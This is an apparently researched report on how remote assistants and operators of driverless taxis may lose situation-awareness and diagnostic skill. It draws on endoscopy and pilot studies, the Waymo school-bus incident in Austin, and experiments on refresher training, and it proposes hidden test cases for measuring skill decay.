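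Much of the drop came from a few doctors. The rate for the five women in the study fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The two centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls. Unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the fall at those centres.

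Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. The second period includes only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor, though they may have done others for screening. Someone with 28 years of experience seems unlikely to lose a skill that quickly, and Osmani suggested that the doctors might instead have changed their habits. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Either a lost skill or a changed habit could lead doctors to miss adenomas, but a changed habit would be easier to reverse, perhaps with just a reminder that the AI is off.

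Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Studies in Norway and Japan found no loss

Two other studies have looked for the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed three years of examinations at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms.

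| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53, no novices |
| What they had to find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
| When they worked without AI | On AI-free days, soon after its introduction | After its removal | In rooms without it, over three years |
| Detection without AI, before and after exposure | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% | No decline |

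Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using the AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This range excludes a loss as large as the Polish study's best estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. Three of the six doctors got worse and three got better. The apparent improvement among the inexperienced doctors disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. They had also gained almost two years of experience on average by the end, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

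Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Relying on AI might therefore make doctors less attentive while they are still using it, and the effect might fade after they stop. This would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

The Japanese study fits that explanation less well. AI remained in use throughout, and doctors presumably worked in rooms with and without it, yet detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before AI arrived continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. However, the study took place at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the AI system, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. General improvement over the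 three years could also have masked a loss of skill.

Together, the three studies make lasting deskilling among endoscopists look less likely than the Polish figures alone suggest, though a short-term fall in attention remains possible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning with AI, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### What carries over to remote operators

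These professionals differ from remote assistants most in what they had learned beforehand. The pilots had mastered hand-flying before they handed most of it over to automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who get less of this training. A remote assistant who can drive only as a last resort may never have driven over a video link outside a training course. The finding that manual skill survives disuse therefore doesn't show whether such a person can steer a taxi out of a dead end.

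This evidence is more relevant to a remote driver who has covered thousands of kilometres and then moves to an advice-only job. The pilot studies suggest that after some months this person would still know how to drive remotely but would do so less precisely. Even that may be optimistic, because an advice-only assistant gets no driving practice, while most of Casner's pilots still flew by hand with the flight director at times and Haslbeck's long-haul captains still made three or four landings a month.

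People can still learn a skill while using automation. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But these trainees did the examinations themselves, with AI pointing things out, whereas a remote assistant leaves the steering to the ADS.

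The pilots' cognitive losses apply only partly to remote assistants. The pilots had trouble with navigation, which a computer had been doing for them on every flight. Remote assistants interpret unfamiliar scenes for the ADS, so a busy assistant practises this all day. The pilot evidence gives more reason to worry about rare faults and about work that the ADS usually does by itself, such as keeping track of a vehicle's progress over several minutes. In the altimeter test, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but most still followed the faulty instrument. An assistant faces a similar problem when a vehicle reports an obstacle on an empty road.

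The link with mind-wandering applies best to operators who watch a moving vehicle for long periods, as the pilots did. Waymo's assistants open one request at a time and have a specific question to answer, so their attention has less opportunity to drift during a request. They may well think about other things between requests, but they have no vehicle to keep track of then.

Waymo's remote assistants see live video next to a drawing of the objects the software has detected, much as endoscopists see markers on suspicious spots. If people search less carefully once they are used to such markers, an assistant might overlook something that the software has also missed. Regular steering practice would probably not help, since the Polish doctors handled their instruments every day. A company could check for this effect by hiding the drawing in a random sample of recorded requests and comparing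 what assistants notice with and without it. Repeating the test with the same assistants every few months would also show whether their unaided performance was getting worse.

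## How advice-only operators can lose situation awareness and diagnostic skill

Remote assistants could get worse at reading streets even though they look at them all day, because the job gives them little practice at some parts of the task. They usually open a scene without having followed what led up to it, look at it with the vehicle's request in mind, and often answer with a word or a click. As the software improves, it also sends fewer of the requests that kept their skills in use. Researchers have studied parts of this with volunteers, but it is still an inference that assistants lose the skills they seldom practise.

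### Entering a scene cold

A driver who reaches roadworks has usually passed the warning signs and joined the queue, so they expect the cones, but a remote assistant first sees the cones without that context. The experts whom Wolf and Diermeyer consulted described an operator who receives a notification, checks and confirms it, and then connects to the vehicle to assess the situation. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, call this having to "drop in".

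Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. Remote assistants probably need longer, because the street is new to them and they see it only on a screen. Yet Waymo's assistants answer within seconds on average, which suggests that they often reply before they have a full picture of the scene, though many questions don't require one.

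Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues studied what people take in from video of a road they have not been following. Ten British drivers watched eight clips filmed from a moving car on motorways, main roads, country roads and residential streets. After each clip, they described aloud what was happening and what would happen next. They mixed understanding and prediction instead of completing one before the other.

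If people read scenes this way, an assistant who rarely learns whether a prediction was right may also get worse at understanding what is on the screen. The experiment cannot show this, because the volunteers were not operators and had no decision to make, and the researchers sorted their descriptions into themes instead of scoring their accuracy.

In a 2021 review, *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, the same team (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues) had argued that situation awareness over a video link differs significantly from situation awareness in an ordinary car. If so, a remote assistant's drive to work maintains less of the skill than it seems to.

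The display also affects how well people perform. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that viewers' awareness was worse when she added a rear-view picture to the video. They made faster and more accurate decisions when they watched 360-degree footage in a headset than on a screen. A company that changed its display between two tests of the same assistants could therefore mistake the effect of the new display for a loss or gain of skill.

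Remote assistants get plenty of practice at quickly assessing a scene but much less at tracking how it changes, so their tracking skill seems the most likely to fade. They need it in emergencies such as the Santa Monica collision that the NTSB is investigating, because people and traffic can move while the assistant is on the phone.

Experience seems to build awareness in at least one related job. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, skilled operators scored 79.25 and beginners scored 71.5 on a test in which people pause mid-task to answer questions about their surroundings. The study compared different people at one point in time, so the gap suggests that operators have a skill to lose but doesn't show how quickly they lose it.

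### How a question narrows the search

A question saves time because it tells the assistant where to look. An assistant asked whether a lane is closed will look at the cones, but may miss something more important, such as a police officer further along who is turning traffic back.

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues raise a similar problem with tests of awareness. When researchers prepare the questions in advance, people can show awareness only of the things the researchers thought to ask about. A driver may have been tracking the weather and get no credit for it. Such a test only fails to measure some of what a person knows, but a job that consists of answering prepared questions could gradually change what people look for, although nobody has tested this.

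Open questions, however, can be hard to answer. In a pilot study for the same experiment, people who were asked only what was happening were unsure what to say, and some of their remarks had little to do with driving. The researchers then added an example of how detailed an answer should be. A company that replaced "Is this lane closed?" with "What do you see?" would probably get slower answers, which might not be better without training.

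Bogg and Birrell designed a display for people monitoring several automated vehicles, with a visual alert that appeared ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions, but it also made the timing of an operator's decisions depend partly on the display. Operators who always have such an alert may get little practice at judging for themselves whether a stop has gone on too long.

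A display can even give the operator the answer. In *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) at the German Aerospace Center tested a seven-screen desk on 34 people with the kind of engineering qualification that German law requires of a technical supervisor. In one simulated request, a shuttle had stopped for a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings. The participant was supposed to see the puddle, recognise the buildings in it as reflections, and conclude that the road was clear.

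But the desk also displayed a suggested action, such as "Give Clearance", and in this case the suggestion was right, so a participant could complete the request correctly without understanding the puddle. The researchers measured how quickly people accepted and completed requests and had them rate their own awareness. We can't tell from those results who understood the situation and who followed the suggestion. An assistant who sees correct suggestions for months has little reason to keep checking them, and would get no warning before the first wrong one.

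### Why short answers give little practice at diagnosis

Suppose a taxi stops in an empty lane and sends the question "Is there an obstacle ahead?" The remote assistant looks, sees nothing and correctly answers "No", and the taxi drives on.

Finding out why the taxi stopped would take more work. The assistant would have to think of possible causes of a false obstacle, such as a reflection, a dirty sensor or a map error, and then look for evidence to distinguish them, perhaps by rewinding the video to see whether the supposed object stayed in one place or moved with the taxi. The assistant can give the one-word answer without doing any of this, and so never learns the cause.

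If the cause is a smear on a sensor, the taxi may stop again a few streets later, and the next request goes to whichever assistant is free. Five assistants might each see one false obstacle and correctly answer "No" without seeing enough to suspect the sensor. A single operator who stayed with the taxi would probably work out the cause by the third stop. The company may well find the pattern in its logs, but then an engineer gets the practice in diagnosis instead of the assistants.

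A remote assistant who answers questions about obstacles all day gets practice at noticing that something is odd, but little at deciding which source of information to distrust. Most of Casner's pilots failed at that step with the altimeter. German technical supervisors may get more practice at it because diagnosis is part of their legal duties.

Operators hired to answer yes-or-no questions may have little diagnostic skill to lose. Decay is a more realistic concern for former test drivers, or for assistants who started when the software failed often and in many ways.

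To measure diagnostic skill, researchers need faults whose cause and timing they already know. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), volunteers supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explores a tunnel, and the researchers plan its failures in advance. They can then compare when an operator steps in with when the robot failed, and check whether the operator's waypoints help it recover. The study compares people with different levels of expertise, but researchers could also use planned failures to retest assistants after a break.

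### Fewer ordinary cases, and rare ones shared by many people

The change in Motional's requests suggests that frequent problems are the easiest for engineers to remove. The remaining cases are fewer and unusual, and how much practice each assistant gets depends on how many colleagues share them.

A hypothetical company has 200 certified assistants and 12 rare events a month, such as a taxi stopped on a railway crossing or a police officer directing traffic against the signals. If any assistant may get any event, each handles one about every 17 months on average. If the company sends all 12 to a team of 20, each member handles one about every seven weeks.

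Averages understate the problem because, by chance, some people get fewer events than others. In the table, events are assumed to arrive at random and to be equally likely to go to each person sharing them. In the last two rows, the 12 events are also assumed to be of four equally common kinds.

| Invented example | Shared by 200 | Sent to a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between rare events | 17 months | 7 weeks |
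| Chance that a person gets none in a year | 49% | Less than 0.1% |
| Average gap between events of one particular kind | 5½ years | Nearly 7 months |
| Chance of getting none of that kind in a year | 84% | 17% |

The lower rows matter if practice with one kind of situation does not carry over to another. An operator who has just dealt with a railway crossing may be no better prepared for a police officer's hand signals. In that case, even operators on the small team would go a long time between situations of the same kind, and the company would have to fill the gaps with exercises.

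Doubling both the fleet and the staff does not shorten the gaps either, because each assistant still covers the same number of vehicles. If engineers then halve the number of rare events per mile, the average gap in the large group rises to almost three years. How much judgement a person loses in that time is unknown.

A team of 20 people working 40-hour weeks has fewer than five on duty at any moment, so a storm or a power failure could produce more rare events than they can handle. The other 180 assistants would then have to help, with even less experience of such events than before.

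The company also has to recognise a rare event before it can send the request to specialists. Software that has misread a scene may label it as ordinary, and the request then goes to the general pool, so the specialists would miss some of the cases that most need them.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

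The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, which is illegal in Texas, but there was no crash.

NTSB's account of the wrong answer is compatible with at least seven explanations, so the error is not clear evidence of fading skill.

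| Explanation | What makes it possible | What counts against it or is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Poor view | Cars passed between the Waymo and the bus. The Waymo was facing east soon after sunrise, so low sun may have dazzled its cameras. | The weather was clear. NTSB has not published the video the assistant saw. |
| Delay | A stalled connection could have left an old picture on the screen. | Waymo's usual delay is a fraction of a second, too short to hide stop arms that stayed out. |
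| Prompt design | "No" could mean that it was not a school bus or that its signals were off. | NTSB does not give the other possible answers, or whether "unsure" was one. |
| Other cars passing | Four drivers had gone past before the assistant replied, which could suggest that the road was open. | It is not known whether the assistant saw them. |
| Inattention | The assistant may have been tired or still thinking about another request. | NTSB gives no details of the shift or workload. |
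| Weak knowledge | The assistant may never have learned which signals count as active. | NTSB does not describe the assistant's training. |
| Decay | The assistant may once have recognised such signals reliably and then gone months without seeing any. | Nothing is known about the assistant's earlier answers or the time since the last school bus. |

Several of these could have acted together. For example, a passing car might have briefly hidden a stop arm when the assistant was already inclined to answer "No" because traffic was moving freely. There is no particular reason to favour skill decay as the explanation. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, so the subject was familiar within the company, though this does not show how often this assistant had to deal with it.

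The prompt's wording matters whatever the cause. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that human guidance must be in a form the vehicle can interpret safely and unambiguously. The Austin prompt combined two questions, and the assistant answered with one word. An assistant who mistook the bus for an ordinary one would have given the same answer as one who overlooked the lights, but the two would need different training.

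Some news reports claimed more than the investigators did. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's request, whereas NTSB gives only the order of events. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), presents the cause as settled, but NTSB calls its information preliminary and has not yet determined the probable cause.

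NTSB had not published a final report by early December 2026. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, expected one to take 12 to 24 months and, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, cautioned against trying to anticipate its findings on the root cause. The investigators have more cases to consider, including a Waymo that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). To test the decay explanation, they would need the assistant's past answers about school buses and the date of the most recent answer.

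### The argument that assistance is not safety-critical

An employer could accept that assistants' skills may fade but not worry much about it, because frequent requests give assistants practice and the work may not need much specialised skill. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues point out in their review that a scene the software can't handle can be easy for a human driver to interpret.

The German desk study supports this view. Participants explored the desk for five to ten minutes, and an experimenter then guided them through each type of request. After that, they accepted requests within six to eight seconds on average and completed them in 29 to 54 seconds, even when they also did a memory task. They rated their own awareness at about 7.6 without the memory task and 6.0 with its harder version, on a scale from −5 to 13. If people can learn routine requests this quickly, a short refresher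 might restore whatever they had lost.

Participants in the study repeatedly handled only the same three routine situations: the puddle, a parked vehicle blocking the lane and a closed road. They never had to reject a wrong suggestion, and the study did not retest them months later. The results are good evidence that routine assistance is easy to learn, but they don't show how well people keep the ability to handle unusual requests.

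The second part of the argument is about the consequences of an assistant's mistakes. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), the industry group behind SAE International's 2023 guidance, holds that remote assistance is not safety-critical. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman explains that the vehicle "retains full responsibility for safe operation". Assistants are there to keep vehicles available for service, not to spot danger and intervene, so he considers frequent requests a possible problem for a company's costs but not for safety.

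German law follows a similar logic. The vehicle must stop safely before the technical supervisor steps in, and it must never need the supervisor's help urgently. Under these rules, an out-of-practice assistant who answers slowly mainly keeps passengers waiting. If the assistant suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the ADS can refuse it. An employer could reasonably conclude that fading judgement will cause some delay and expense, and spend its training budget elsewhere.

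In Austin the safeguard did not work this way. The car had stopped correctly, and it decided to drive on after the assistant answered. An ADS can check a suggested path against its sensors because it can detect a cyclist itself. But the Austin car presumably sent the question about the bus because it could not resolve it alone, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The ability to refuse advice therefore gives a vehicle the least protection on questions it cannot answer without a person.

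An example from AVSC's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, has the same weakness. A vehicle finds temporary lane markings leading onto the shoulder, where it is not normally allowed to drive. It requests confirmation, the assistant approves, and it follows the markings. If the assistant has misread them, the vehicle can still avoid hitting anything, but it may not be able to detect that it should not be on the shoulder.

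The wrong answer in Austin removed a safety margin. Traffic has to wait for a school bus so that children's safety does not depend on a last-second stop. The car might still have avoided hitting a child who ran into the road. In the recall the month before, Waymo told the regulator that its cars' systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while the cars drove past school buses.

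The opposite mistake would have done much less harm. If the bus's signals had been off and the assistant had answered "Yes", the car would have waited for no reason. Whether a fading skill causes delay or danger therefore depends partly on which mistake people tend to make. Companies could reduce the danger by having the car stay put whenever an assistant is unsure, but cars would then block lanes more often.

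However, waiting for an operator's answer can endanger people outside the vehicle even if everyone inside is safe. Brettin and colleagues argue that a situation the ADS cannot manage may lead to an unreasonable risk, and many of the incidents discussed in *When Stopping Fails* required first responders to get remote help or disable the self-driving system by hand. Schrank and colleagues cite a news report that Cruise's driverless taxis blocked an ambulance and delayed a patient's journey to hospital.

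Koopman writes that remote assistance could become a safety problem because the vehicle may fail to request help when it is "driving confused without realizing it". This seems to have happened with school buses in Austin and elsewhere before the January incident. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains that cars stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again too early. The software had calculated that the cars might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and it put clearing the road ahead of waiting.

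The fault appeared with a software version released on 20 August 2025. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with it, all between 25 September and 14 November, and updated every affected car by 17 November. The recall report attributes the violations to the software's decisions and does not mention remote assistance. If the cars sent no requests for help, no remote assistant, however well trained, could have prevented the violations.

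Koopman's warning is therefore well founded. On the public record, which is very incomplete, cars that drove on by themselves may have caused more violations than assistants did. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA still has to determine what caused the incidents.

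The number of incidents that followed a wrong answer from an assistant would show how far AVSC's position holds in practice. If there were many, assistants' ability to read a scene is part of the system's safety, however the standard classifies it. If there were almost none, better software would help more than better-practised assistants. Engineers might also respond by having cars send a question about every stopped school bus. Assistants would then get much more practice at recognising the signals, but children's safety would depend on their answers more often.

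## Training for the skills each role leaves unused

Employers can use practice to make up for how rarely some events occur, but the practice has to exercise the skill at risk. Steering will not teach an assistant to recognise a false obstacle, and operators who may have to drive over a video link need driving practice, because answering questions will not maintain that skill.

### Matching the practice to the skill

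Remote assistants who can take control as a last resort need to practice steering a real or simulated vehicle over a video link, with a delay that varies as it does on a mobile network. A recording won't work, because the picture has to change when the operator turns the wheel. Operators who only give advice can skip this training.

Recordings work much better for training situation awareness. A trainer can play video of an unfamiliar street, stop it, ask the assistant what each road user is about to do, and play the rest. The assistant learns at once whether the prediction was right, which seldom happens with live requests. Some clips should run for several minutes, since assistants get little practice at following a scene as it changes.

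To train diagnostic skill, an exercise needs a scene that the vehicle's software has misread. A trainer could take a recording of an empty lane and add a false obstacle to the software's drawing of the scene, which is shown beside the recording. The assistant should report that there is no obstacle, name a likely cause of the error, and point to the evidence for it. An assistant who wants the car to creep forward for a better view needs a simulation, because a recording shows only what the car actually did.

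Nobody seems to have tested this matching on remote operators. It follows from what each task demands.

### What the companies say they do

The letters to Senator Markey, in the file that opens with Interiano, describe training in some detail. Four of the programmes compare as follows.

| Company | Before live work | Once on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulations that replay real events, supervised work on the live tools, and a test for each request type | Monthly coaching on sampled cases; recertification every six months |
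| May Mobility | A course of several days, simulations, then supervised work with live vehicles, at first away from public roads | Managers observe shifts and turn poorly handled sessions into simulations |
| Motional | About 60 days of classroom lessons, closed-course practice and supervised work | Regular training, including on new kinds of situation |
| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases and an evaluation by a team leader | Random audits of requests; operators with a gap in their knowledge leave active duty for coaching |

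Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires remedial training before the assistant returns to live work. May Mobility counsels people one-to-one after a poor session and dismisses those whose problems persist or are severe enough. Zoox adds training when its tools change or its service area grows. Aurora investigates how an error happened and may change the software or procedure instead of retraining the person, which is sensible when a confusing prompt caused the error.

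None of the letters includes results such as pass rates or scores over time. The industry guidance from SAE International offers companies suggestions on training.

Much of this training also depends on somebody noticing a mistake. An assistant who has handled no unusual cases for a year has made no mistakes on them, so neither an audit nor a counselling session will cover such cases. Scheduled retraining avoids this problem, but Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to say how often retraining is scheduled.

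### What a six-month interval can do

An assistant who uses a skill on every shift usually goes only a day or two without it, or a few weeks when on holiday. Recertification can catch bad habits and teach new rules, but the skill itself will have decayed little. A good score on common questions is therefore almost no help in judging whether six months is the right interval between recertifications.

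The interval between training sessions matters for skills that the job hardly uses. At the average rates for motor tasks, six months is enough for people to lose about half the accuracy they gained in training. One experiment suggests that much of the loss in manual control comes sooner. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 novices to hold a simulated aircraft steady with a sidestick, correcting its pitch (nose up or down) and its roll (tilt to either side). Each person did 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. One group came back after six months, another after three and six, and a third after two, four and six.

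At the end of training, the participants' average error was about 1.3 degrees in pitch and 1.8 degrees in roll. On their first return, it was 0.19 degrees higher in pitch and 0.58 degrees higher in roll, but they were still far better than beginners. The people who first returned after two months had lost about as much skill as those who first returned after six, so Wijlens and colleagues concluded that skill drops quickly and then levels off. However, each group had only 12 or 13 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

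Five runs, or seven and a half minutes of practice, brought the two-month group back to its earlier standard, but the same amount was not enough for the three-month group. This is only weak evidence for short, frequent sessions, because at six months the people who had practised twice in between did not do reliably better than those who had not practised since training. The task also had no video delay or traffic, so the results do not establish how much practice remote drivers need.

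Even so, an employer that offers last-resort control should probably not wait six months between training sessions. Half an hour a month for each operator permitted to use it adds up to 600 hours a year for 100 operators and 30 hours for five.

As of February 2026, Waymo had not used its tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder in live operation, so operators' skill with it depends entirely on training. Waymo does not say whether its six-monthly recertification includes the tool.

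If the recertification test covers every type of request an assistant may receive, nobody goes much longer than six months without some practice at each type. But a type can be so broad that the test misses rare requests. An assistant might pass a test on blocked lanes that included cones and parked vans but no railway crossing. An assistant who meets one particular kind of rare event every five and a half years, as in the earlier example, would recertify about 11 times between live cases, so the content of the tests would matter far more than their timing.

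If assistants know the test date and revise the week before, the test measures how well they perform after revising. Rare requests arrive without notice, so an assistant's first attempt at an unannounced exercise is better evidence of what they had retained.

### What experiments on refreshers have found

Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and their colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum have done the most systematic work. They study process control, the job of running plants such as refineries. Like remote assistants, plant operators mostly leave the work to automation and step in for unusual events.

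Kluge and Frank published two experiments in 2014, each with 68 people who had learned to start up a simulated plant. In the experiment on skill, the refresher was either more practice or a demonstration of the procedure. Both helped people keep the skill, but the demonstration took more mental effort. In the experiment on knowledge, people either rehearsed the steps without operating the plant or took a knowledge test. Both groups remembered the procedure, but their skill at carrying it out declined moderately. Similarly, a remote assistant who passes a yearly quiz on school buses may know the rule but still miss a stop arm on the screen.

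Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, then compared three refreshers on three versions of the task. They recruited 240 engineering students, 80 for each version, and analysed data from 226. The students had three or four minutes to start up a waste-water plant by setting valves and heaters. In one version, the 13 steps always came in the same order. Another added steps that depended on the temperature reading they saw. The third required them to carry out two sequences at the same time.

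A week after training, a quarter of each group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another quarter did it once without help, after being told that a small town's water supply depended on them. Another quarter did written exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors, and the rest did nothing. A week later, everyone started up the plant without help. The table gives the share of possible mistakes they made on the first attempt.

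| Refresher | Fixed order | Steps depend on readings | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice runs | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test run | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

At the end of training, the groups had averaged between 11% and 27%. Those averages use each person's best run, so comparing them with a first attempt two weeks later exaggerates the loss. Comparing the refreshers with each other is fairer. Practice did best on all three versions, although its lead over the test run was not always large enough to rule out chance.

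The version with readings is the closest to remote assistance, because the right action depends on what the person sees. In that version, the refreshers as a whole did not reliably reduce mistakes. Students who had done the written exercises produced an average of 0.6 litres of purified gas, compared with about 350 at the end of training. The practice group averaged 106 litres and the test group 160.

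Frank and Kluge suggest that a test run may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they describe each method as taking about half an hour. Across the three versions, people made fewer mistakes after practice. Practice looks like the better choice where a mistake can put a taxi in front of a lorry.

Real requests can also be stressful. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, put some of their 76 students through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a cold panel in white coats, then had them start up the plant two weeks after learning how. Students without a refresher did significantly worse. Stress made the students worse at a side task, checking the level of a tank every 50 seconds, but did not reduce the amount they produced. An operator moving a stranded taxi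 while police wait might similarly steer well enough but forget to check the rear camera. Training for last-resort control should therefore include some stress and a side task.

All these participants were novices, and the breaks lasted weeks. Newer trials take place in the workplace. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now*, gave 24 trainee chemical technicians a short virtual reality refresher on emergencies and found fewer errors and faster responses. They also tried a game-like teamwork exercise with 45 people during their normal work, again with encouraging results. The trials are small, but they show that short refreshers can fit into a working day.

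### Why rehearsing known failures may not be enough

In the Bochum comparison, students practised and were retested on the same procedure. A remote assistant may have to solve a problem that no trainer thought of. Psychologists distinguish repeating a learned task after a delay from using the same skills on a new problem, which Frank and Kluge (2017) call adaptive transfer. A refresher could help a great deal with repeating a learned task but very little with solving a new problem.

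Suppose a May Mobility assistant misread a reflection in a wet road, and the company turned the session into a simulation exercise. Colleagues who took it would probably recognise the next reflection. But they might also learn that the answer to a wet road is "go ahead", which would be dangerous if the road had a hole in it. When Casner and colleagues gave Boeing pilots unexpected faults, those who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airlines did no better than the others.

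Familiar failures are still worth rehearsing because many recur. Shepardson reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses by the time the company issued its recall in December 2025. An assistant who had practised on a dozen different stopped buses would presumably have been better prepared for the question in Austin the following month.

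Varying the exercises should also help assistants with new problems. A trainer can show the same false obstacle with several causes, or the same wet road with and without a hole, so that assistants have to look for evidence and can't rely on remembering the answer. The library should also include failures from other cities and companies, because one built only from an employer's own poor sessions leaves out every error its reviewers missed.

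### How good scores can hide a loss

Waymo uses two measures, correctness and handling time. Both are reasonable for routine work, but an assistant could lose much of their diagnostic skill without either getting worse.

Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a vehicle that has badly misread the scene. An assistant answers 99% of ordinary requests correctly and used to catch 90% of misread scenes, but now catches only half. The share of all requests answered correctly falls from 98.99% to 98.95%, too small a change for a manager to notice.

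Reviewing a sample of cases does not solve this. A team leader who checks 50 of the assistant's answers each month has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one misread scene in a month, and about a 45% chance over a year.

Handling time can fall as the skill fades. An assistant who stops rewinding the video or comparing it with the software's drawing will answer faster, and nearly all the answers will still be right. Measured by speed and accuracy, this looks like growing expertise. It may be, since experts also skip checks they do not need. Only difficult cases can distinguish expertise from a fading skill.

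### A test with hidden cases

An employer could measure diagnostic skill directly by adding prepared cases to the ordinary queue. They would look like live requests, but no vehicle would be waiting for the answer. Waymo already replays recorded events in training and uses software to assign requests to assistants, so it probably has most of what it would need to run such a test. None of the seven companies describes one in its letter, though Zoox says it regularly tests its assistants.

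The cases should include questions with a false premise. An assistant who is asked which lane is closed will tend to pick one, and the test should show whether they notice when no lane is closed. These examples are invented, except for the wording of the school bus prompt, which comes from the NTSB account of the Austin incident.

| Hidden case | Question on the screen | What the assistant should notice |
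|---|---|---|
| Wrong premise | "Which lane do the cones close?" | The cones are stacked on a parked lorry, and every lane is open |
| Faulty report | "Can the vehicle pass the obstacle?" | There is no obstacle; the mark moves with the car, so a sensor may be dirty |
| Rare scene | "Is the traffic light green?" | It is, but a police officer is holding the traffic |
| Brief evidence | "Is this a school bus with active signals?" | Passing cars hide the stop arm for most of the clip |
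| Ordinary case | "Which lane do the cones close?" | The left lane, as the question assumes |

Assistants must be able to reply that the question is wrong or that they are unsure. After some training cases, the software should ask them what they think happened and what they saw that supports that explanation. Their answers would show whether a correct "No" came from a sound diagnosis or a lucky guess.

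The ordinary cases show whether an assistant is flagging indiscriminately. Suppose two assistants each flag eight of ten faulty cases, but one also flags one of 20 ordinary cases and the other flags ten. The first is much better at telling a good question from a bad one. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the correct-flag rate gives the first assistant 75 points and the second 30.

To show decay, the employer would have to test assistants once they had reached a good standard and again after, say, three, six and twelve months, with new cases each time. Half should get set A first and half set B, so that an easier set is not mistaken for improvement. A comparison group should practise on other faulty reports throughout. If this group's scores held steady while the other assistants' scores fell, lack of practice would be the likely cause.

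The employer should also record how long each assistant had gone without a similar live request before each hidden case. Because hidden cases also give assistants practice, the employer should use few of them and withhold the answers until the study ends. The software should hold back hidden cases when real vehicles are waiting for help.

Ten faulty cases are too few to judge one assistant. Someone who catches 80% of faults on average will often score anywhere from 70% to 90% by luck. With 100 assistants, the average would be accurate to within a few points, which is enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70% across the team. The results should therefore guide the training programme, and nobody should lose their certification over them. If assistants could lose it over a single missed case, they would put their effort into spotting which cases were fake.
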